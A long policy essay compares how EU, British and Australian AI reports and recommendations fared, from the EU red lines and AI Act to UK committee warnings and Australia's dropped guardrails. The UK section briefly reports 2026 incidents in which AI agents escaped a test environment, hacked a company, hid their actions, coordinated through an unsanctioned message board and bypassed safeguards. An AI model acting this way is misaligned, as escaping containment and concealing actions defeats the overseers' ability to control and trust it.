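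Klöver and Fanta reported, however, that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. This is the most concrete evidence for Metzinger's charge, since work on ethics displaced work on regulation. But the delay was short, as the members had expected to deliver the second report in May or mid-2019 and published it on 26 June.

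### The red lines return in June

Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides of the earlier dispute, were jointly responsible for drafting the recommendations. ALLAI, an organisation that members of the group had founded, summarised them in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The first item on its list is a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals with AI, and the fourth is to define red lines in discussion with those affected. The members also urged governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance, which they called "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", as quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019). They invited scientists to debate a possible moratorium on offensive autonomous weapons, according to *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*, a comment by COMECE,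 the body that represents Catholic bishops in the EU.

One likely reason the group could accept in June what it had cut by April is that the audience had changed. The guidelines were for companies, and a company that endorsed a list of forbidden uses might find one of its own products on it. The recommendations were addressed to governments, and a ban on Chinese-style scoring of citizens would cost European firms very little. The members also left it to others to decide the other red lines.

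In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now, a digital rights organisation that employed one of the group's members, Fanny Hidvegi, welcomed the scoring ban and the call for criteria, but complained that the overriding aim was to get AI into use everywhere as soon as possible. The complaint had some basis. In the leaked text described in Eurosmart's *EU general approach for 'trustworthy' artificial intelligence*, the call for red lines sits among 33 recommendations on helping Europe catch up in a global race.

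### From the recommendations to the AI Act

By the summer of 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first hundred days. Instead, she produced a discussion paper in February 2020. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed the law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

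| Disputed subject | Guidelines, April 2019 | Recommendations, June 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Acceptable if justified and proportionate | Ban on mass scoring | Banned if it leads to unfair treatment |
| Mass surveillance | A concern | Governments should refrain | Live facial recognition by police banned, with exceptions |
| AI posing as human | A concern | Duty to disclose | Duty to disclose |
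| Autonomous weapons | Support for a common legal position | Debate on a moratorium | Military uses excluded |
| Long-term risks | Regular assessment | Not among the main proposals | Duties for makers of the most powerful models |

The ban on social scoring passed most easily. The Commission proposed to ban social scoring by public authorities. Amnesty International's *EUROPE* (2021), which was otherwise scathing about the proposal, called this ban "a welcome step". The member states and the European Parliament then extended it to companies. The enacted ban applies only when a score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the original behaviour, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Legislators therefore adopted the June ban with conditions much like those in the April guidelines.

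The main dispute was over surveillance. eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* reports that on 1 April 2021 more than 50 organisations asked the Commission for an explicit ban on biometric mass surveillance. A draft of the law that leaked that month did prohibit mass surveillance, according to Telangana Today's *EU plans ban on AI for mass surveillance, social credit scores*. The published proposal instead prohibited the police from identifying people live in public places by their faces or other bodily features, with exceptions. The Parliament voted by 377 to 248 for a resolution opposing automated recognition in public spaces, according to EACCNY's *Use of artificial intelligence by the police*. In 2023 it adopted a negotiating position that removed the exceptions, but the member states insisted on restoring them. Police may now use live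 recognition to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. They may also search recorded footage afterwards, subject to rules.

The Parliament won some bans that were not in the Commission's proposal. One prohibits indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Another prohibits reading emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Campaigners still consider the list incomplete. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, described calls for "red lines", the term the expert group had dropped, against several uses of AI on migrants.

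The expert group's red line on autonomous weapons never became EU law. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states keep those powers. The debate moved to the United Nations, where governments have discussed such weapons for years without agreeing a treaty. The mandate of the UN expert group on these weapons expires at the end of 2026, and states have to decide whether to extend, adapt or replace it, according to SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025).

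Long-term risks returned in the AI Act, though nobody in the group had planned it that way. The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators who were still negotiating the law added duties for the makers of the most powerful models, who must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's preamble lists among these risks models that copy themselves and problems with controlling whether a model does what people intend, which is close to the third example in the December 2018 draft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Gladstone AI used the same figure as an example of a threshold above which nobody should build a model at all. California's later transparency law covers some of the same dangers. The Act has no rule on artificial consciousness, the first of the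 group's three examples.

### The prohibitions in late 2026

The Act's original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties on makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The delays have affected a different part of the law, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications. The Commission proposed postponing these rules in November 2025. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. They kept the existing prohibitions and agreed to add another, against AI tools that make sexual images of people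 without their consent or depict the sexual abuse of children.

### Whether the softening mattered

Metzinger feared that a mild text would take the place of law, but the EU now has binding prohibitions on some of the uses he wanted to rule out. Whether the mild text led to those prohibitions is harder to establish. The group's June report is a plausible source for the ban on social scoring, because it recommended the ban less than two years before the Commission proposed it. But China's experiments with scoring had already made the idea notorious in Europe, and hardly anyone in Brussels was defending it.

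For the other subjects, support from outside the group seems to have mattered more than anything its members wrote. Campaigners and a majority in the Parliament supported limits on surveillance. AGI received attention once millions of people had used a chatbot. The Parliament also supported limits on weapons, but the EU lacked the power to act. Stronger wording in April 2019 would probably not have changed these outcomes. It might have helped the Parliament on facial recognition, because members could have quoted the Commission's own experts against the exceptions, though the governments that wanted those exceptions had their own reasons.

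The guidelines more clearly influenced the rest of the Act, whose preamble cites them. The group had set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, good data and transparency. These were much less contentious among the members than the red lines. Versions of them became legal duties for high-risk systems, but companies will not have to comply with those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

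## British reports that were accepted in full and British warnings that were not

The British government has treated two kinds of official report on AI very differently. Parliamentary committees choose their own subjects, and several have issued warnings about AI. Ministers have also commissioned reports on questions they set. Since January 2025 the government has backed all 94 recommendations in two of the commissioned reports, 50 on using AI for economic growth and 44 on regulating it in healthcare. Over the same period it has not introduced the law on the most powerful AI models that the Labour Party promised before it took office in July 2024. British reports allow a fairer comparison of framings than reports from different countries do, because they were received under the same conventions and by much the same civil service.

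### The peers who gave odds and dates

The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, issued the first warning, a mild one. *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a select committee report published in April 2018, argued that Britain could lead the world in ethical AI. The committee thought a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage and proposed a voluntary code of five principles, the last of which would deny AI any autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Ministers were already setting up new advisory bodies on AI and could agree with much of the report.

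A second Lords committee reported in February 2024 on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The government had hosted the world's first AI safety summit three months earlier. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the peers complained that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. They wanted ministers to promote opportunities and deal with near-term risks to security and society, and warned that Britain would otherwise fall behind competitors and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. They also called the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage, "real and growing". Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) reported their fear that a few firms could "rapidly consolidate control of a critical market".

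Tech Monitor reported that industry observers were surprised because the Conservative government had taken a hands-off approach to AI legislation. Both views had some basis, since ministers had talked a great deal about extreme risks and founded an institute to study them but had placed no new legal duties on anyone.

The same peers attached both likelihoods and dates to their judgements about disaster, which very few commissions have done. They expected language models mainly to make existing crimes easier in the near future. They thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain and did tens of billions of pounds of damage was not likely within three years, but they could not rule it out. They were almost certain that no threat to human existence would emerge within three years, and thought it highly likely that none would within ten.

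Readers can roughly check these judgements. The three-year period ends in February 2027, and no such catastrophe has happened so far. The ten-year judgement rests on the phrase "highly likely", which British intelligence analysts use to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. If the peers meant the same, they were allowing a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential disaster by 2034. They probably did not mean to suggest so high a risk, since they presented the judgement as a reason to concentrate on other things, and words of probability need numbers beside them to prevent this kind of confusion.

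The headlines about too much safety also left out half of what the committee asked for. The peers admitted that nobody had reliable warning signs of a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities. They wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models and thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. The committee complained most loudly about the focus on distant dangers, but it also wanted stricter regulation than the government did.

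Ministers set out their position four days after the report appeared, in a wider statement of AI policy. They accepted that every country would eventually need binding rules for the most powerful systems, but thought it was too early to write them. Their formal reply to the committee that spring kept to existing policy. In May a Commons committee raised a practical problem with waiting. According to a press release carried by Wired-Gov, its members were concerned by suggestions that the new AI Safety Institute could not get access to some developers' models before release, although pre-release testing was meant to be a major part of its work.

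### The incidents of 2026 and the Commons inquiry

The next parliamentary warnings followed real events. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and reached the internet. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took steps to conceal what they were doing, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), noted that the agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient.

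Ten days later another committee of both Houses, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which drew its examples from ordinary life. It described employers using AI to flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and systems that profile prisoners in ways that affect Black and minority ethnic people most. The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and objected that the large developers could pass liability to whoever used their systems.

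The Commons business committee then took up the security risks. It first heard evidence on 13 October, from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The committee put their evidence straight to a second panel, of current staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The members agreed their report four weeks later, on 10 November. Seven of the eleven belonged to the governing Labour Party, including the chair, Liam Byrne, a former minister, so the government could not easily dismiss the report as opposition politics.

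The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Its first chapter, "The prize and the peril", begins with the benefits of AI. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. From these, the committee calculated "up to" £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both sums use the top of the OECD range, while the bottom gives about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years. The French commission of 2024 had also used the upper figure of 1.3 points.

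The members cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who had described rogue actors' interest in using AI to plan attacks and develop biological weapons. They also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot withdraw once published. Chinese companies are producing more of these models, which are cheap and easy to adopt and could spread through the British economy before the government had examined them.

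The committee treated recent incidents with some restraint, using three clauses of its summary to say that AI agents had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. These events had happened, which put the committee in a stronger position than Gladstone AI's 2024 report, which relied mainly on private fears and forecasts. But an agent's escape from a badly secured test shows that a company's containment failed, and is weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The committee's central claim, that frontier AI is advancing "faster than our ability to manage its risks", has no probability or date attached, so the MPs risked their reputations less in 2026 than the calmer peers did in 2024.

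### Why safety is supposed to help growth

The committee's title combines the two framings that British governments have usually kept apart. The committee argues that the economic benefits of AI depend on businesses and public services using it widely, which they will not do unless they trust it. It adds that recent incidents have damaged that trust, and that rules making AI safer would restore it and so help growth. The American commission of 2021 similarly argued that commanders would refuse to use unreliable weapons, and the EU's expert group hoped to sell trustworthiness as a European brand.

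The second step, from greater trust to greater adoption, is the weak one. People often keep using products they distrust, such as social media, and a company may adopt AI because its competitors have, whatever its managers think of the developer. Rules that reduce distrust will do little to speed up adoption if distrust barely slows it. The committee's growth figures do not support this step, since the OECD was not comparing a Britain with guardrails to one without them.

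The growth argument works better for some rules than for others. The human rights committee found that developers can often pass liability on to their customers, so a small accountancy firm that lets an AI agent file its clients' tax returns may have to pay if the agent makes an expensive mistake. A law that made developers responsible for their own faults would remove a good reason for the firm not to use the agent. The firm would gain much less, at least directly, from a rule about how OpenAI secures its training runs. That rule has to be justified mainly by the harm it prevents, which is a legitimate reason to have it, but "growth" is then a poor description of its purpose.

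The government has adopted the premise that trust requires safety, but not the conclusion that it requires a statute. A government witness quoted by UK Parliament listed the "building blocks of trust" as public-sector expertise, beginning with the AI Security Institute (the renamed safety institute), and then quick regulation where things go wrong. The witness added that "static forms of regulation" might not suit what was coming.

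### The ten gaps and the prime minister's four principles

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, most of which exist because the AI Security Institute is good at testing models but is not a regulator. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily and can stop. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, the company decides.

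Some of the gaps arise before a model is released. A developer may use a new model internally for months, to write its code or train the next model, and the members wanted controls on this stage as well as on release. They also wanted developers to produce evidence of safety beforehand, an independent party to verify it, and a public authority able to halt a release. They thought no single measure would be enough and suggested that five might be needed together: targeted legislation, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

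This is a large request, although the members did not present it as an emergency programme. Granting it would make an institute that depends on goodwill part of a system with legal force. A cautious minister could agree to close only one or two of the gaps, such as the lack of protection for whistleblowers, and the list makes it easy to see which ones a government has left open.

The formal reply is due in mid-January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a first answer on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees. Byrne asked him how Britain would protect itself against AI systems that were advancing faster than people's ability to keep them safe. Burnham replied with four principles, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong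 and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage the risks. And AI should be a force for good that stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne told him that these "echo a lot of the principles" in the committee's report. The comparison below includes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament.

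| Gap the committee found | Nearest government offer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreed limits on acceptable harm | AI Security Institute to publish international standards for discussion |
| No legal power to examine models | Possible power over some developers in the cyber bill |
| No independent verification | Third principle |
| Weak controls on training and internal use | First principle, in general terms |
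| No safety evidence before release | Voluntary testing |
| No compulsory incident reports | Second principle; the cyber bill covers serious attacks on essential services |
| No power to stop a release | First principle, without a legal power |
| Weak safeguards for models nobody can recall | Fourth principle, in general terms |
| Poor liability and redress | Not in the principles |
| Poor protection for whistleblowers | Not in the principles |

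Byrne was right about the themes. But most of the gaps the committee identified are missing legal powers, and Burnham offered principles for an international conversation. He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. A G20 agreement would do more than a British law could, if the United States and China joined and kept to it. Until there is one, his proposal places no new duty on developers in Britain.

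The transcript gives little evidence that the committee changed the prime minister's mind. Burnham said his intervention had come from conversations with other leaders and people at the AI companies, and from the AI Security Institute, which had written to him the day before. He had also promised in September, before the inquiry opened, to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The committee gave him an occasion to speak and a well-informed questioner, and may have supplied some of his vocabulary.

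In its letter, the institute wrote that it believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this passage aloud, including the qualification, and said he did not want to alarm anybody. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, quotes him as saying, without the qualification, that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

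Besides stating principles, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. A recent attack on the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools, had given him a new domestic reason to act. He told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Such attacks can prompt a government to release money for cyber defence within a few weeks, but they have less effect on the harder question of what to require from American developers.

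### Fifty recommendations for growth

The commissioned reports were better received at first. In July 2024 the new Labour government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the state research agency ARIA, how Britain could use AI to grow its economy and improve public services. His AI Opportunities Action Plan appeared on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the same day that the government would take forward all 50. Officials marked nearly all of them as agreed in their detailed reply and a couple as partly agreed, so "all 50" slightly overstated the count, though it was fair as a political summary.

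Clifford framed AI as a race, though in mild terms. He argued that Britain should make AI rather than just buy it, and should move quickly while it still had an advantage in research. He asked for far more public computing power, "AI growth zones" where developers could get planning permission and electricity for data centres more easily, and a unit to support British AI companies. He also recommended continued support for the AI Security Institute and money for regulators, but presented safety as one of the conditions for growth.

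Ministers then did much of what he had asked. They published a long-term plan for computing in July 2025, promised up to £500 million for the new unit, and named growth zones in England and Wales. They deserve less credit for Isambard-AI, the powerful public supercomputer that opened in Bristol that summer, because the previous government had announced it in 2023. Labour had also cancelled a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh in August 2024, then promised £750 million for one in June 2025. That promise may be a success for the plan, but the government was partly restoring what it had cancelled five months before the plan came out.

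The government accepted Clifford's recommendation on copyright but had not carried it out nearly two years later. Clifford had proposed reforming the rules on text and data mining, the automated copying that developers need in order to train models, so that Britain would be at least as attractive as the EU. The government consulted on an exception that would let developers use published works unless the owners opted out, but musicians, authors and newspapers fought it hard. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in the autumn of 2026 Narayan, a minister, told an audience that it was still "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain because of copyright. A lawyer Breese consulted thought this overstated, since training on unlicensed material usually exposes a developer to a civil claim and not to prosecution. Even so, a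 minister would not have described the law this way if the reform had been made.

In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness complained that Clifford's plan had "little action on mitigating AI risks and no mention of human rights". The first part is somewhat harsh, given the money for the institute, but it describes the balance of the document well enough. In a letter of September 2026, Onwurah asked how Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, which invests public money in research, after accepting a lobbying post at Anthropic. He took the job long after writing the plan, so the job does not show that he wrote the plan for the company's benefit.

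The plan has also lost its original department, the technology department, which Burnham abolished in 2026. Ministers admitted in September that parts of the department had still not been reassigned, according to Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. Clifford's plan is probably safer than the American chip research centre was when its sponsors left office, since the same party is still in power, but someone must still take over responsibility for each commitment.

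### Forty-four recommendations for healthcare

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received an even warmer reply. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, describes the commission's task in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The commission was to advise on future rules for AI in medicine, including who is accountable when it goes wrong. It was also meant to support the government's ambition to make the National Health Service (NHS) the most AI-enabled health system in the world and to attract investment. The commission was therefore advising on how to regulate so that the NHS could use more AI, since the government had already decided that it should.

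The commission's 119-page report came out on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October in *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the MHRA, which had also published the recommendations. Several departments are unlikely to have started considering the proposals and agreed a 42-page reply in 26 days. The commissioners had consulted officials across government and the health system while they worked, so the officials presumably knew what the report would recommend.

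The exercise was still genuine. The commissioners also gathered evidence from the public, clinicians and industry, and they concluded that rules written for conventional devices needed to change. A heart monitor works much the same way ten years after approval, but a developer may update a scan-reading AI tool every few months, and an update can make it worse for some patients. The commissioners therefore wanted regulation to continue throughout a product's life.

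The government promised less than the total of 44 recommendations suggests. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA committed to issuing draft guidance by December 2026 on handling changes to devices that adapt over time. It also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies test AI devices under the regulator's supervision. The agency will begin consulting next year on the commission's first recommendation, about deciding which AI products count as medical devices and how risky they are. It will "explore" a staged approval that would let the NHS use promising tools earlier under close monitoring. A timetable for all 44, naming whoever is responsible, will follow by spring 2027.

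Most of these recommendations have therefore reached only the first stage of adoption. A consultation may lead the agency to a different conclusion, and a promise to explore a change can be kept without making the change. Ministers accepted most of the Lords' 2014 proposals on public inquiries but carried out almost none. The healthcare commission's recommendations have better prospects because a permanent agency with staff and legal powers supports them. That support would be a better reason for confidence than the government's acceptance of all 44.

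### What the commissioned reports had in their favour

Whether a government accepts every recommendation depends largely on how the work began. Ministers who ask how to grow an industry have already decided that it should grow, and they choose an author who agrees. Officials who help with the drafting can remove proposals that their department would otherwise have to refuse in public. The business committee had no such filter, so its members could ask for a power to halt the release of a model without first finding out whether any department would support it. For the same reason, the public could learn something from their recommendations that ministers had not already decided to say.

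The requests also differed in difficulty. The MHRA already decides which medical devices companies may sell in Britain, so it can ask for more evidence under its existing powers. The NHS buys many of these devices, which gives developers of diagnostic software another good reason to accept the MHRA's rules. The companies that build frontier models are mostly in America and China, and Britain is a minor customer. A minister would need a new power to require similar evidence from OpenAI, and the company might leave Britain rather than comply.

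In these cases, the outcome follows who commissioned the report and who stood to lose from its recommendations more closely than whether it emphasised growth or harm. The copyright proposal was framed around growth and had the government's agreement, but it stalled because well-known people stood to lose from it. The healthcare commission was largely about preventing harm, and ministers accepted everything it proposed. The 2024 Lords committee asked for more attention to opportunity, yet its request for compulsory tests did no better than later requests from more alarmed committees.

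### The promised law on frontier AI

The best test of that explanation is a proposal that ministers made themselves, without a committee having to persuade them. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation. Rough noted that by October 2026 the government had still not introduced legislation on the subject. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it the power to make some rules on AI safety, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power.

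The government narrowed the bill before it disappeared. The witness who criticised Clifford's plan said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that even the consultation on it had been delayed. When Byrne asked in September 2026 what the government's position was, Narayan (2026) replied that it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference shortly afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

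Breese reported his two reasons: Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and copyright law forbids training frontier models there. He concluded that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence. Even if he was right, the committees were worried about models that companies build in California or Hangzhou and people use in Britain, and British copyright law does little about how those are trained. The picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

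The minister made a better case on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that laws to protect children in textile mills achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate to enforce them. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to look to law alone. The comparison is a good one, and it supports the committee at least as much as the minister, because an Act of Parliament gave the first four factory inspectors the power to enter mills. The AI Security Institute has many more experts but lacks that power and must still be invited.

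By December the government was giving a franker reason for refusing. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on the 6th that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took legal action. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also thought compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. The government did not lack warnings, since only days earlier the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

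The fear about access deserves to be taken seriously. Britain has no AI developer in the same class as the American companies. If those companies delayed their models, British firms would have weaker tools, and the people defending British computers might have older AI than their attackers. The institute's arrangement with the companies is valuable because it covers models that nobody else outside the companies has seen. A badly designed law could lead the companies to give the institute access later and less willingly, with lawyers involved.

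*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article opposed to new powers, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. In the EU, which has the AI Act and many other rules, the figure was 11 per cent. A difference of four percentage points is a real loss, but much smaller than losing access to frontier models. The comparison may understate the effect of compulsory testing, which the EU does not impose in the form that the British committee has in mind. The EU is also a much larger market, so companies have more reason to accept its rules. Byrne's answer to Reynolds, that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, is legally sound but leaves open what happens if a company declines the terms.

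The government has meanwhile been seeking some of these powers through an amendment to the cyber bill, which it proposed on 19 October, a month before the committee reported. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing a repeat. On Smith's much broader reading, an AI developer based anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it if it refused.

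If Smith is right, the clause would partly address the second and fifth of the committee's gaps, and would give Reynolds a version of the legal duty he rejected on television. Its stated purpose would be to protect power stations and hospitals from hackers, which hardly anyone opposes, and it would not use the words "frontier AI bill". The committee was not responsible for the clause, since the amendment came first. The details would be left to further regulations, and ministers have promised to consult industry before writing them.

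## Australia and India on whether AI needs a law of its own

British ministers promised a law on the most powerful AI models and have yet to introduce one. The Australian government got as far as publishing ten draft duties for people who develop or use high-risk AI, and three ways of writing them into law, in September 2024, but dropped them fifteen months later. In India, an expert committee advised in November 2025 that the country did not need a separate AI law for now. Both countries get most of their advanced AI from foreign companies, so their advisers had to consider what a national law could achieve and whether it would cost their own businesses more than it cost the foreign developers.

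### The Australian case for acting before harm occurs

The Australian proposal began with a public consultation in 2023, which drew 510 submissions. Ministers concluded in January 2024 that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. According to Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, the industry minister then appointed a temporary group of experts to define "high-risk" AI and advise on compulsory testing, transparency and accountability. The members included specialists in law, ethics, technology and First Nations values. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) names four of them, three of whom were professors at ADM+S, a university research centre.

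The experts agreed that AI differs enough from other software to need its own rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) used this advice to argue for a law. Officials pointed out that AI systems can act without a person approving each step, spread a mistake very quickly, and make decisions that nobody can trace. They called the current system "not fit for purpose" for these risks, and compared AI with gene and nuclear technology, which Australia regulates while people are still developing them.

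Suppose a company uses software that unfairly rejects women who apply for its engineering jobs. Australian law already forbids this, but an applicant has to suspect discrimination, find evidence inside a system she can't inspect, and bring a complaint. By then the software may have rejected thousands of others. The proposed duties, which officials called guardrails, would have required the developer and the employer to test the software beforehand, tell people about its use and put somebody in charge of its risks.

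The department's evidence of harm was mostly sound, though several examples came from abroad, including a recruitment tool that Amazon had scrapped and a British algorithm for grading exams. The evidence gave weaker support for a new Australian law, because some of the harms, such as discrimination, were already illegal. The department also argued that regulation would help the economy, since low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI.

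Australia's proposals paper set out three ways to make the guardrails compulsory. Parliament could add them to existing laws one sector at a time, pass a framework law and amend existing laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

### A Senate majority for an AI Act

The Senate had set up its own Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. It held six public hearings and received 245 submissions, according to AAP, the Australian news agency. The committee's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists as members two senators from the governing Labor Party, two from the opposition Coalition, one Green and one independent. In November 2024 the majority, led by a Labor chair, made 13 recommendations, beginning with an AI Act for high-risk uses.

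The majority argued mainly that if ministers amended one law at a time, they would start with whichever subjects seemed most urgent, and some rights would "fall through the cracks". Ministers would also have to keep reopening many laws as the technology changed. The senators admitted that a single Act might duplicate existing rules, but thought the wider coverage justified this. They wanted the Act to name large language models as high-risk and to cover AI that affects people's rights at work.

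The senators gave catastrophic risks only four paragraphs of evidence, mentioning that the most advanced models might help someone design chemical weapons or might evade human control. They were angriest about data and copyright. They sent Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which ones had supplied users' data for training AI. Google answered that it trained only on publicly available data. Meta confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. In a recommendation on artists and writers, the majority referred to the "unprecedented theft of their work" by multinational companies.

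The senators noted that support for adapting existing laws came particularly from the big technology companies. This was a little unfair, because the public broadcaster SBS also doubted that Australia needed a separate AI law, and the country's human rights commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, wanted the government to adapt existing laws first and then identify problems that needed specific rules.

The Coalition senators used stronger language than the majority but asked for less. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds called AI an "unprecedented threat" to cyber security and privacy, and called the government's inaction "a disgrace". They would accept an AI Act only as a last resort, arguing that it would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity". They also opposed classing every use of AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk. Their alarm is consistent with distrusting a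 particular remedy, but they did not say which other measures would deal with the threat.

The independent senator David Pocock supported every recommendation and wanted faster action. Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, asked for a guardrails bill in the next sitting period and money for a national AI safety centre in the next budget. The government didn't introduce the bill, but it announced a safety institute a year later. Pocock's extra request for a safety centre therefore fared better than the main recommendation of the committee, which the government's own party chaired.

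### The productivity argument against the guardrails

In December 2024, weeks after the senators reported, the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission how to raise productivity, which had grown more slowly in the decade to 2020 than at any time in 60 years. The commission is a permanent, independent agency that advises on economic policy. Capital Brief, a business news site, reported that its interim findings of August 2025 included a call to pause work on the guardrails.

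The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report, puts the likely gain in labour productivity from AI at about 4.3 per cent over a decade, with considerable uncertainty. That is roughly 0.4 per cent a year, and about half of the lower estimate that the French commission had published in 2024. The commissioners raised three objections to the guardrails:

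- The government had not checked which harms existing laws already covered, or could cover after a small amendment.
- The proposal treated every general-purpose model above some unspecified threshold as high-risk. A café owner who used ChatGPT to write a menu would have been using a "high-risk" model.
- The guardrails regulated procedures such as testing and record-keeping, which do not themselves prevent harm and which some industries, such as medical devices, already had to follow.

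The commissioners wanted regulators to review their own laws before Parliament considered anything broader. They preferred laws that forbid a harm however someone causes it. Their example was a law Parliament passed in 2024 that makes it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The law covers AI deepfakes and will still apply if people start making them some other way.

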